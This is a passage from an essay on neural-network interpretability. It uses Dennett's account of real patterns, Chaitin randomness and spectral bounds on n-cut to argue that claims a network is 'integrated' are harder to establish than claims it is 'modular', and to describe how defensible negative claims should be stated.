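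A good division can reduce the number of variables a theory needs by far more than half. Wimsatt gives an example from population genetics with ten genes that have two variants each. Without simplifying assumptions, a theory that predicts how one of these genes will evolve needs 524,799 variables. If organisms mate at random and the variants of different genes occur independently of each other, ten variables are enough. If the genes' effects on survival and reproduction also add up, one is enough. These reductions are valid only to the extent that the assumptions hold, and real populations may violate them.

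Dennett also describes patterns in terms of betting. Two people bet on the next dot in a series, one using a simple pattern and expecting many errors, the other using a complicated pattern and expecting few. If both patterns are real, both people make money. Dennett points out that astrologers also have an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has become rich by betting on them. Betting is a useful test for a division of a network into parts because it concerns cases the analyst has not yet seen. A division passes if it correctly predicts how the network will respond to new inputs, or what will happen when an experimenter ablates one of the groups.

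By this criterion, some divisions are better than others, but it does not select a single one. In Dennett's view, two patterns can be equally real even if they sometimes lead to different predictions, and there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them correct. He contrasts this with the philosopher Donald Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations of a person to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which never disagree after conversion. Rival divisions of a network, like Dennett's patterns, can lead to different predictions.

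Dennett also argues that knowing how a pattern arose need not determine how to describe it. Scattering dots around five centres and then sharpening the edges can produce pictures much like the original bars. Someone who knows a picture was made this way may still reasonably describe it as five bars with some errors, because that is the simplest description. Similarly, a complete record of a network's training might not determine how best to divide it.

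Even with Dennett's criterion, the analyst has to decide whether the description must reproduce the weights, the activations or only the outputs, and how many errors to accept in exchange for a simpler description. Dennett speaks of a "loose but unbreakable link to observers". His account therefore supports the view that a network's parts can be real, but judgements about those parts still depend on the method.

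### Why "integrated" is the harder verdict

The argument causes much more trouble for a verdict of "integrated" than for one of "modular". Let U be the collection of all the sets of units that an analyst is willing to consider. For a set of units u and a partition p of those units into at least two groups, let s(u, p) be a score that is low when the groups are well separated. The network is modular, at a threshold θ, if

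s(u, p) ≤ θ for at least one u in U and one p.

It is integrated if

s(u, p) > θ for every u in U and every p.

A researcher can support the claim that a network has a partition with a low n-cut by presenting one. Anyone who has the network's weights can add them up to check the n-cut, without trusting the algorithm that found the partition, and finding a different partition later cannot refute the claim. Critics can still object that the low score comes from rescaling neurons, or that the groups have no function, but these objections concern particular groups, which an experimenter can ablate.

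A single exception would make the second claim false. Choosing the wrong units can easily hide an exception, as Dennett's pictures illustrate. If the dots of a noisy picture are divided into sets of four and each set is replaced with a single symbol, the result looks almost random, because sets of four do not line up with bars that are ten dots wide.

For a fixed weight graph, the n-cut of any partition into k groups is at least the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues can sometimes show that no good partition exists. Filan and colleagues cite related theorems, the Cheeger inequalities, which also guarantee that a good division into two exists when the second-smallest eigenvalue is low.

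However, even such a proof can depend entirely on the choice of units. Consider a linear layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs in which every weight is either 1 or −1, with the signs in a Hadamard pattern, so that the weights of any two outputs agree on exactly half of the inputs. The weight graph ignores signs, so all its edges have equal weight. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0 and the next 2,046 are all 1, so no division into k groups can have an n-cut below k − 1, which is the chance level. For two groups alone, this rules out more than 10⁶¹⁶ divisions without checking any of them.

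If the outputs go into a residual stream, an analyst may rotate the axes. A suitable rotation gives each input its own output direction, with a weight of 32 and no connection to any other, so the layer becomes 1,024 separate chains. The proof that the layer has no good partition is still correct, but it applies only to partitions of the neurons. A Hadamard pattern of this size can follow a short rule, and the same rule describes the rotation, so the chains are a real pattern by Dennett's criterion and not a product of arbitrary mixtures.

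Even if analysts could consider every possible description, they would face a more basic limit, because beyond a certain complexity nobody can prove that a series has no pattern. Dennett takes his definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if no description of it is much shorter than the series itself. Chaitin also proved that for any consistent system of mathematical proof, there is a length such that the system can never prove that a particular series has no description shorter than that length. Finding a short description does prove that a series has a pattern.

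Considering more sets of units can change a result from "integrated" to "modular", but never the reverse. A "modular" result is not necessarily more trustworthy for this, because with unlimited mixtures every lossless linear layer would count as modular. Researchers therefore need to decide which units to allow, and how heavily to penalise complicated ones, before they see the results.

### What a negative claim can say

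A defensible negative claim states which possibilities the researcher has ruled out. For a particular weight graph, the researcher might write, "With each neuron's incoming weights normalised, no division of these neurons into 2 to 20 groups has an n-cut below 90% of the chance level." They could prove this from the eigenvalues if those were high enough. The network could still have separable groups of directions, or separable groups of neurons under a different relation.

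When no proof is available, the researcher can report a failed search together with evidence of what the search would have found. Suppose the search is tested on a random sample of 60 networks with planted groups and recovers the groups in all of them. The researcher can then say with 95% confidence that it misses such groups in fewer than 5% of networks of that kind. If the same search finds nothing in a trained network, that is good evidence against groups as distinct as the planted ones, provided the trained network resembles the test networks in the ways that affect the search. Without such a test, a poor score could mean that the algorithm failed to find groups that were there.

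Negative claims based on synergy need similar limits, because recoding two units can remove the synergy between them, as in the XOR example. Another laboratory can check a claim such as "these two heads carry 0.5 bits about the next token only jointly, under BROJA", because it specifies the parts, target, timescale and redundancy function. The claim that "the model processes information as an integrated whole" specifies none of these, and to establish it a researcher would also have to rule out separable parts under all other reasonable choices of units.
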